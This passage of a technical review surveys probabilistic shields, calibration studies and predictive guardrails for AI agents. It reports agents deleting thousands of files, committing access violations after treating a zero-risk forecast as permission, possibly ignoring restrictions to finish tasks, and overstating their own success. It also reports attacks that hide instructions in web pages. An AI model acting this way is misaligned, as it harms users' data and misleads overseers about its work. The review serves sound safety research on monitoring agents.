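In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Datalog, a logic language of facts and if-then statements, and attach a probability to each uncertain fact. In their example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing.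 The email leaks sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

If these facts are independent, the risk from A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool may fail only on sensitive files, which makes the risk from A 10%. A and B may also never leak in the same case, which makes the total 30%. A shield that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email if it assumed independence but block it if it assumed the worst case.

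The worst-case calculation rests on two inequalities that hold however the facts are related:

P(*X* and *Y*) ≤ the smaller of P(*X*) and P(*Y*)

P(*X* or *Y*) ≤ P(*X*) + P(*Y*)

Assuming that failures are independent can make a risk estimate far too low. If two events each have a probability of 5%, the probability that both happen is 0.25% if they are independent, but it can be as high as 5% if they are not. Suppose a developer runs a redaction tool twice on the same file, and the tool misses sensitive data 5% of the time. The second run probably misses whatever the first one missed, so the risk that both miss it is still 5%. A shield that assumes independence would estimate 0.25%, one-twentieth of that risk.

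Computing the exact worst case requires considering every combination of true and false facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the resulting bound is never lower than the exact worst case. Computing this bound took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for recorded runs from two agent benchmarks.

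At risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, their method caught every run whose worst-case risk was above the limit, and at least 98% of the runs it blocked were above the limit. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the risky runs on one benchmark. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. When the researchers specified that sensitive files tend to occur together and that redaction failures are independent, only 61% of the runs the simulation blocked at the 20% limit were above it, compared with 98% for their method.

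### Where the probabilities come from

In these experiments, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier and redaction probabilities for the agent benchmarks at random instead of using real failure rates. They then compared each method's result with the exact worst case computed from the same numbers. The results confirm that the calculation is accurate, but not that a 30% bound would hold for actual leaks.

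For real use, they recommend testing each tool on labelled cases and using an upper confidence limit for its failure rate. If the redaction tool fails in 10 of 100 tests, the 95% upper limit is about 16%, which raises the bound for the email from 30% to 36%. The test cases must resemble those the agent will meet, and the method assumes that an attacker can't influence when the tools fail.

The classifier's probabilities must be calibrated too. If files that it rates at 20% are sensitive 40% of the time, the true worst case in the email example is 50%, but the shield will still report 30%. The rules do break the calibration problem into smaller questions, and a company can label thousands of files as sensitive or harmless much more easily than it can collect thousands of recorded leaks. This is probably the best reason to prefer rules to a single risk score for a whole action.

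The bound assumes nothing about how facts are related, so it can become useless in long runs. Suppose an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive. The worst-case bound is 100%, although the true risk is 2% if the files are always sensitive together. A shield that relies on the bound would block the agent from sharing the result at any risk limit below 100%, unless somebody can say how the files are related.

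The rules may also be wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model some shell commands by hand because their effects depended on other commands inside them, and they note that agents often write scripts that nobody could have modelled in advance. In the Claude Code incident, a rule stating that recursive deletion affects only the files inside a folder would have made the command look safe.

### Which risks suit a rule

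Lin and colleagues suggest dividing the work between shields and uncertainty estimates. A shield with a checkable specification suits dangers that people can describe in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and unauthorized access. Its protection doesn't depend on how well the agent judges its own reliability. Uncertainty estimates carry no formal guarantee, but they can cover failures that nobody can write as a condition on the state, such as a confident wrong answer. In a combined system, the shield would limit the worst damage, and the estimate would determine when the agent should ask a question or hand over to a person. Lin and colleagues found little work on this combination in their survey of 120 papers.

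For a coding agent, checking for links before a recursive deletion belongs on the shield's side of this division and needs no probability. If a user says "Clean up old branches", a rule can require permission before the agent deletes anything on the remote server, but it can't determine whether the user meant the request to give that permission. Counts from earlier runs are weak evidence of a new user's intention, so either a language model has to estimate the probability or the agent has to ask.

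## Are agents calibrated about whether they will succeed?

If a language model has to estimate the risk of an action, the shield can be no better than that estimate. The three approaches differ in how accurate the estimate must be. A trained predictor has to give accurate probabilities, conformal calibration needs only a good ranking, and learned chains and explicit rules depend less on a language model's judgement. These differences raise four questions. Can language models forecast whether an agent will succeed at its task? Can they forecast whether it will cause harm? Can anyone certify a low rate of rare harms from the available data? And does a guarantee still hold in real use, where the shield intervenes, conditions change and people attack it?

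Most measurements concern success, because coding benchmarks already record whether an agent's solution passes its tests. These measurements show how well models judge an agent's work when the outcome is clear, but they can't establish whether models foresee harm.

### A hundred coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote a patch for each task. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the patch would work, and could read the code but not run it.

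The second agent gave one estimate before the work began and another after reading the finished patch. In a further test, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after bug search | AUROC before / after / after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
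| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

The estimates made after the work were between 2 and 3.5 times the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful patches were below 30%.

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates scored worse than a constant guess would have. The model succeeds 35% of the time, and guessing 35% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The model's own scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.40. The other two models also scored worse than a constant guess at their own success rates in all three conditions.

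Discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures, was also poor. It was slightly worse after the agent had read the patch than before, even though the patch should have been useful evidence. With only 100 tasks, the differences are well within the margin of error (the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex after the work was 0.46 to 0.70). But discrimination fell for all three models, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of a browser setting without being able to look it up. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, which then failed.

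Polling several models would not have helped much. In 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before work began on whether the patch would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those tasks.

### What rescaling can repair

A developer who has records of past outcomes can correct overconfidence without changing the model. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. For the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after doing the work, it reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues don't report a separate test set for this correction, so the error on new tasks may be larger. Even so, much of the overconfidence was a fixed bias that a simple formula could remove.

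The corrected estimates are still of little use, because the AUROC stays at 0.58. If the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, then with that AUROC and a success rate of 35%, about two-thirds of the corrected estimates would lie between 29% and 42%, and a user would learn little more from them than from the average. To catch 90% of the failed patches, the user would have to reject about 84% of the good ones.

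The bug search lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 or 12 percentage points whether the patch worked or not, so Platt scaling alone did better. It lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimates by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for successful ones, which suggests that the search sometimes found real faults, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance. In one such case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The reviewer that looked for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another function would still leave the new field out of the output.

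Rescaling can give a confidence score a very low ECE even when the score can't separate successes from failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares several confidence measures for small coding models. On command-line tasks where DeepSeek-Coder succeeded 22.5% of the time, rescaled token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006, but their AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Their Brier score was 0.175, about the same as for a constant guess of 22.5%. Three other methods had worse ECEs, between 0.04 and 0.09, but better Brier scores and AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.73. A developer choosing by ECE would therefore have picked the only one of the four methods that couldn't tell successes from failures. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also notes that flattening the scores can bring ECE close to zero but does not produce a misleadingly good Brier score.

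Better discrimination requires more information, some of which may already be inside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares reasoning models' stated confidence in their answers with estimates from a probe, a small classifier that uses the models' internal activations. The probe's estimates were almost perfectly calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. The study tested question answering, not agent runs, and developers can use a probe only if they have access to the model's internals.

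### Confidence while the work is under way

A shield has to decide before each action, when much of the run is still to come. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also asked agents to estimate their chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. These drops were almost no help in predicting which runs would succeed, because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

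*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend in several models. The study gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 software tasks with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ because these agents judged their own unfinished work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent as the judge.

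The models' judgement did not reliably improve as they worked, either. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures after finishing than after their first tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early on, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but it later fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly caught up on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

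The best results come from agents that search the web for answers to hard questions. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step of such searches. At the last step, the average AUROC was 0.85, far above anything Kaddour and colleagues measured. Flagging every finished run with a confidence below 80% would catch 46% of all failures, and 95% of the flagged runs would be failures.

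Halfway through the run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues explain that these agents often abandon one line of search and try another, so confidence at the midpoint may refer to a line unrelated to the final answer. On one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run.

An agent that works on files can't start again as easily, because its earlier commands have already changed something. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on command-line tasks and found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. That is encouraging for shields, which matter most where actions have lasting effects. In the web searches, however, confidence was still far too high. Halfway through, it averaged 77% while the success rate was 31%, and at the end the ECE was still 0.34.

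High confidence at the last step is useful for deciding whether to accept an answer or start again, but it comes too late to stop a deletion at step 12.

### When a wrong estimate leads to a bad decision

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with $1 for a correct solution and a $1 penalty for a wrong one. The model could decline a contract and was told how its earlier attempts had turned out. Half of the contracts were too hard for the model, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

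The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, which were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and began to make money, although its discrimination had not improved and its stated estimates had fallen only a little. In effect, it had raised its threshold for accepting a contract. This is evidence for the conformal approach, because the model's ranking was already good enough to be useful once the cut-off was right.

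With equal gains and losses, a contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above 50%. If a failure cost $99 instead of $1, the threshold would rise to 99%. An agent that succeeds only 70% of the time when it states a 99% chance of success would then lose heavily. Accidents on somebody's laptop are usually closer to the $99 case than to the $1 case.

An agent's estimates can also be worst when it acts on them. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this with a chess variant in which either player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of at least 50%. If it had been calibrated, at least 31 of those pieces would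 have been royal, but only one was.

This result overstates the general problem. According to Joshi, this model was also the worst calibrated of the 15 in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of confidence on multiple-choice questions. Four other model configurations were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, with between 8 and 24 captures each. The royal piece is also less likely to be among those an opponent leaves open to capture. Its location was nearly unpredictable, so a calibrated player would have given every piece a low probability. Even a program with access to the game's internal state could not reliably do better than giving every piece the same probability.

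That selection effect also applies to shields. An agent tends to propose actions it expects to work, so its proposals include a disproportionate share of the actions whose chance of success it overestimates. Its calibration may therefore be much better on randomly chosen actions than on the actions that reach the shield.

Agents also don't always act on their stated beliefs. On turns in Joshi's main test where the model had named at least two candidates, 74% of its captures were of pieces it had not named. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three smaller models on five games with hidden information. The models' beliefs about the opponent's hidden state were 0.25 to 0.29 from the reference in total variation distance, so they could misjudge the probability of some event by that much. Their moves matched those beliefs only slightly more often than chance. If an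 agent's stated confidence doesn't guide its actions, a shield can't rely on it to indicate what the agent will do next.

### Newer models

Kaddour and colleagues' exact figures may be out of date because the models they tested now have newer versions, but there is no sign of steady improvement. *ConfidenceBench* found that larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues saw a trend towards less overconfidence across successive Claude models but no such trend across GPT or Llama models.

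More recently, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. Even so, GLM-5.2's Brier score on the first benchmark was 0.21, worse than the 0.20 or better that a constant forecast at its true success rate of 73% would have scored.

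Other tests also found overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1 across five agent benchmarks and three estimation methods. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, but were better calibrated when given more information.

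Part of the bias may come from how developers train these models. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Joshi cites later work suggesting that this may be because the reward models used in such training give higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the answer is good. If training can damage calibration, a different reward might restore it.

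### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success at every step of a task. The agent attempts each task six times. Every step of an attempt gets the same label *Y*, which is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Besides smaller terms for formatting and for spreading out the estimates, a stated confidence *c* earns

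reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

which is highest when *c* = *p*. With a true chance of 20%, for example, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.35, so the agent gains nothing by sounding confident.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the method. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. A control agent, rewarded for formatting but not for calibration, still had an ECE of 0.43.

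Hathidara points out that much of this improvement consisted of learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so their forecasts were at best slightly better than the constant one.

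Discrimination is hard to measure here because it is confounded with the number of steps. A successful attempt ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one can go on for much longer, so a late step nearly always belongs to a failure. A score that falls with every step would therefore separate successes from failures well, even if it used no other information about the attempt. In recorded runs from three environments, the step number and the length of the agent's output together reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The trained confidence reached 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, so it did better only in the third environment.

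The same problem affects methods that multiply the confidences of every step to score a whole run, because the product shrinks as the run gets longer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tested this by replacing the confidences with random numbers. The products of these random numbers could still flag failed runs on some benchmarks, though hardly at all on the REAL benchmark.

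Hathidara therefore also looked at the first three steps alone, where the step number has no predictive power. Training raised the AUROC on these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. After training, 56% to 66% of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training and 20% of early steps overall. A user could act on this gain by letting the agent continue only when its early confidence is high.

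But the agent had mainly learned which tasks were too hard for it. When Hathidara compared good and bad attempts at the same task, the AUROC in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version improved significantly. In TextWorld, a similar text game, training did raise this same-task AUROC in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

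For a shield, the comparison within a task matters most. Knowing that a task is difficult helps a user decide whether to give it to the agent. But once the agent has started, the shield has to distinguish a mistaken command from one that would have been fine.

Larger models can make such distinctions to some extent once the work is finished. Suvarna and colleagues had GLM-5.2 choose the best of a small model's 32 completed attempts at each task. Its choices passed the tests 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect one. But a completed attempt contains error messages and test output, and a shield has no such evidence about an action that hasn't happened yet.

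### Why forecasting contests look different

Language models do much better at forecasting world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points by summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latter gap is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark, which compares models with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

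These results make it hard to argue that language models can't estimate probabilities well, but they are less relevant to shields than they look. The tie with professionals shows how the two teams compare, not how well calibrated either one is. The bot team also included only the ten best performers in the contest, whereas a developer may ask an ordinary model for a quick estimate. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

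The questions also differ. Forecasts of public events can draw on news and on how often similar events have happened. An agent forecasting whether its own patch works has to find the mistakes in it, but it would probably have corrected any it had noticed, so those that remain are mostly ones it can't see. This suggests leaving the estimate to a separate predictor with different information, though Kaddour and colleagues' results show that a second copy of the same model is not different enough.

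Contests also score every forecast against the outcome, so builders can learn what works. Hathidara's training relies on the same kind of feedback. An agent that performs thousands of file operations a day gets plenty of feedback on whether its code runs but very little on rare accidents.

### Successful runs that cause harm

Even a perfect forecast of success would not measure the risk of harm. The coding agent that deleted 48,218 files could have rebuilt its testing environment correctly and still deleted them along the way. Another agent may fail to fix a bug but leave everything as it was. Benchmark tests normally check whether the requested feature works, so they would count the first run as a success and the second as a failure.

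Suppose an agent completes 700 of 1,000 tasks and causes harm in ten runs, seven of them among the completed ones. The harm rate is 1% for both successes and failures, so a perfect forecast of success has an AUROC of 1 for success and 0.5 for harm. A shield that used this forecast to refuse every run that would fail would stop 300 runs and prevent three of the ten harms. Harm could also be more common in successful runs, for instance if an agent finishes more tasks by ignoring restrictions that would have slowed it down.

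A developer could define success so that any run with harm counts as a failure. Then

P(harm) ≤ 1 − P(success)

This bound is valid but loose. GPT-5.2-Codex has a 35% success rate on SWE-bench Pro, so the bound shows only that its risk of harm is at most 65%. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the bound is still 5%. Showing that a run stays within a 1% risk budget would require a success forecast of at least 99% that is accurate at that level, where the agents in these studies have been most overconfident. Because ordinary failures are much more common than harm, the failure rate is a poor estimate of the risk of harm. A better estimate requires asking about harm directly and checking the answers against cases where it occurred.

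## Can models foresee which actions will break a rule?

A language model can forecast harm directly by serving as a world model. Given the current state, an agent's proposed action and a list of rules, it describes what the action would do and which rules that would break. Language models have learned from their training text what many commands and buttons do, so nobody has to list the possible states of a particular laptop first. Several research groups built guardrails on this idea in 2026, but most of their forecasts end in a label or a severity score rather than the probability that a probabilistic shield needs.

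### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to get a Python project running. The agent may try to change the computer's main Python installation, which gets the project running but breaks other programs that rely on the old version. A guardrail that checks only whether a command looks dangerous would probably allow this change.

Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the user's task, a text description of the screen, the proposed action, up to seven recent steps, the agent's plan and the safety rules. The model predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle the agent can't remove later. The model doesn't simulate every later step, because such simulations tend to diverge from what really happens.

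The model then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose another action. The score represents how serious the predicted violations are, not how likely they are. An action with a 5% chance of breaking a rule gets the same score as one with a 95% chance if the model lists the same rule for both.

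Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent that used GPT-4o. In 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the agent followed the safety rules 99% of the time with SafePred, compared with 87% without a guardrail. On WASP, where attackers have hidden instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks.

The evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm is weaker. In the 44 OS-Harm tasks that involve a delayed risk, the agent already followed the rules in 41 without a guardrail, and SafePred raised this to 44. A general safety warning in the prompt did the same, but the agent then completed only one task. The 35% success rate that the paper gives for SafePred on these tasks is the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. The paper's other figures imply 11 successes out of 44, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

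In a separate test, SafePred labelled recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail that makes no forecasts, reached 89.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a predictive guardrail depends on well-calibrated predictions, but did not include calibration among their main measurements.

### Four other guardrails

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train one model to summarize what will probably happen in the rest of a run and then use that summary to label the run so far as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. Averaged over three benchmarks, the rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes was 7.2% with these forecasts and 12.3% without them. Replacing the forecasts with summaries of what really happened next lowered the rate only to 5.2%. When the model could read only the first quarter of each run, the rate was 28.0%.

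*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the guardrail on the server that supplies an agent's tools. A language model predicts the state after a tool call and labels it safe, critical or unsafe, where "critical" means that nothing has gone wrong yet but some available tool could cause a catastrophe. SafeMCP blocks calls that lead to unsafe states and withholds the dangerous tools in critical ones. For instance, it can remove the tool for switching off a firewall before the agent tries to use it. Like a classical shield, it formally aims to exclude every action with any chance of leading to an unsafe state, but it relies on the language model's predictions instead of an environment model.

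*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next phone screen in words and then labels the action safe or unsafe. Its model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and 72.7% for GPT-5.1. On MobileRisk, the model flagged 79% of unsafe runs and about 40% of safe ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.61 for the CORA phone shield. But the model received each run in full in this test, so the result measures how well it recognises harm, not how well it foresees it.

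SeerGuard's experiments also suggest that predicting an effect is a different skill from recognising it as harmful. Training a model only to predict screens raised its score on questions about the next screen from 70.2% to 71.4%, but reduced the share of unsafe runs it recognised from 64% to 51%.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model's written forecast with a small neural network that updates a compact summary of the run at each step. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and produces two scores between 0 and 1, one for immediate harm and one for risk that builds up over the run. The training target for the second score is 1 at the first harmful step and the step before it, and shrinks exponentially for earlier steps. The second score therefore reflects both how soon and how often harm followed in the training runs, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50%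 probability of harm.

In DreamGuard, "calibrated" refers to the thresholds. DreamGuard records the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, then uses a conformal method to choose a threshold that few safe runs will exceed. This limits false alarms but not missed harms. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, with the same thresholds, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones.

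Lin and colleagues also retested SafePred and found that it caught between 14.7% and 37.5% of unsafe runs on four benchmarks. On one of them, it flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones, which is worse than chance. DreamGuard had been trained on that benchmark and SafePred had not, so the comparison favors DreamGuard. Still, the result is far from 99% compliance and suggests that SafePred's performance depends heavily on the tasks and rules.

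The main results for these five systems include no ECE or Brier score for the probability that an action causes harm. SafePred and DreamGuard produce scores and the other three produce labels, but none of the five has been shown to produce output that matches how often harm occurs.

### Does a forecast make an agent safer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three agent setups in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the first, the agent received no forecasts from a world model. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guard checked the agent's actions before they ran and sent back any that the world model rated too risky. The agent then had to propose another action, which the guard also checked.

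The study used four language models, each as both agent and world model. HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows, scores agents from 0 to 100 on whether they respect limits on tools, files and information, and separately on whether they finish the job. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks. Each cell below gives the result without forecasts, with optional forecasts and with compulsory checks.

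| Agent | Safety score, digital workflows | Completion score, digital workflows | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

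Compulsory checks improved safety on digital workflows for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most but also lost 8.4 points of task completion. On simulated household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash completed more tasks safely with the checks. The case for compulsory checks is therefore reasonably good for digital workflows but weak for household tasks.

Compulsory checks also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used per task. On digital workflows, the average task used about 850,000 tokens with the checks, 6.3 times as many as the 135,000 used without forecasts. On household tasks, the ratio was about 3.2.

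Optional forecasts made little consistent difference. The agents asked for one in only 25% to 47% of digital workflows. They usually changed their proposed action after a forecast, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was 0% to 20%. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission. One prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of 0.0 and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded an access violation.

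Using a different world model did not remove these problems. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, compulsory checks raised the safety score by 2.7 points when based on forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash and by 3.7 points when based on forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 points when based on Qwen's own forecasts.

### Accurate predictors that miss risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, separately from the agents' decisions. At a given point in a run, each predictor received the history, the proposed action and some rules. It had to predict whether a particular action in the recording would break a rule, and if so, which rule. The furthest target was the sixth action in digital workflows and the third in household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

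Many predictors were fairly accurate but poor at finding violations. Accuracy, like the Brier score, can look good simply because most actions are safe. If 50 of 1,000 actions break a rule and a predictor flags ten of them and no safe actions, its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of violations it catches, is 20%.

Recall often fell after the first action, as did the predictors' ability to name a rule that the action broke. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict what happens in agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly, and some household results recovered at the third action. Predictors generally missed more violations when they received only general safety advice or rules extracted from other tasks. Asking a predictor to work through the intermediate steps did not reliably help. With the full rules, it improved Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy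 at the sixth action but reduced its recall.

These tests measure the reliability of yes-or-no answers, not calibration. The difference matters most for distant actions, because a predictor has to predict both what the agent will do and what the consequences will be. Suppose the agent's sixth action has a 20% chance of breaking a rule, and nothing in the history helps predict when it will. A predictor that maximizes accuracy will answer "no" every time and miss every violation. If it could answer "20%", it would be perfectly calibrated. Low recall several actions ahead may therefore be partly a result of requiring yes-or-no answers.

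The question also covers only one action at a time. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes it with people's names still in it and then acknowledges that the publication succeeded. Only the third action counts as a violation. A prediction of "no" for the fourth is correct, even though the names are already public. A shield needs the probability of harm from the proposed action to the end of the episode, which answers about single actions don't provide.

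### Corrupted forecasts and real outcomes

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the compulsory checks but altered the forecasts. When they replaced the explanations with unrelated text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that a guardrail can improve safety even if the agent doesn't use the forecast's content.

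That conclusion needs a qualification, because this change made the explanation useless but left the yes-or-no risk judgement intact. The guard could still block actions that the world model classified as risky. The fall in completion suggests that good explanations had helped the agent find an acceptable alternative. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, removing, replacing or garbling the explanations lowered both safety and completion.

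Also reversing the risk judgement, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky, gave Qwen an even higher safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

The researchers then replaced the forecasts with real outcomes. They ran each proposed action in a sandboxed copy of the environment and gave the guard and the agent the result. Gemini's safety score rose ten points to 82.4, while Qwen's and GLM's fell slightly, to 84.7 and 73.8. So for two of the three agents, knowing the exact result of the next step did not improve safety over a language model's forecast. A sandbox run of one action can't show that a harmless step now will make a violation likely later, and it can detect only the harms that its checks cover.

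Risk scores can be unstable. In one household run, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although its output mentioned that the strip was still live. The guard allowed the action, which failed the safety check. The hazard was the same both times, so at least one of the two scores must have been inaccurate.

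### Training on the share of unsafe outcomes

*ProbGuard*, a text guardrail unrelated to the run-time monitor of the same name, estimates the chance that a language model's complete answer will be unsafe from its first few tokens. It is trained on probabilities because the same opening can lead to a refusal or to dangerous instructions, and a single label would hide that uncertainty.

The researchers let the language model finish each opening 16 times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words. A second model, the judge, labels each complete answer safe or unsafe. The target is then

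target = number of unsafe answers / 16

and the guardrail learns to minimise

loss = −target × log(estimate) − (1 − target) × log(1 − estimate)

If four of the 16 answers are unsafe, the target is 25%. An estimate scores best when it equals the target, as with the Brier-score reward in Hathidara's experiments.

A model could also learn calibrated estimates from one answer per opening, given enough data, because the best estimate for a group of similar openings is still the share that ended badly. Sampling 16 answers per opening makes each target less noisy and gives the researchers a frequency to compare with the estimate for each opening.

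The guardrail receives the probabilities that the language model assigned to its 50 most likely tokens at each step, rather than only the tokens it chose. In tests on three language models and three sets of prompts, the guardrail's Brier score averaged 0.029, compared with 0.142 for the best competing method. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037, compared with 0.131. According to the abstract, it had the best calibration in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, but in one of them a competing method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE.

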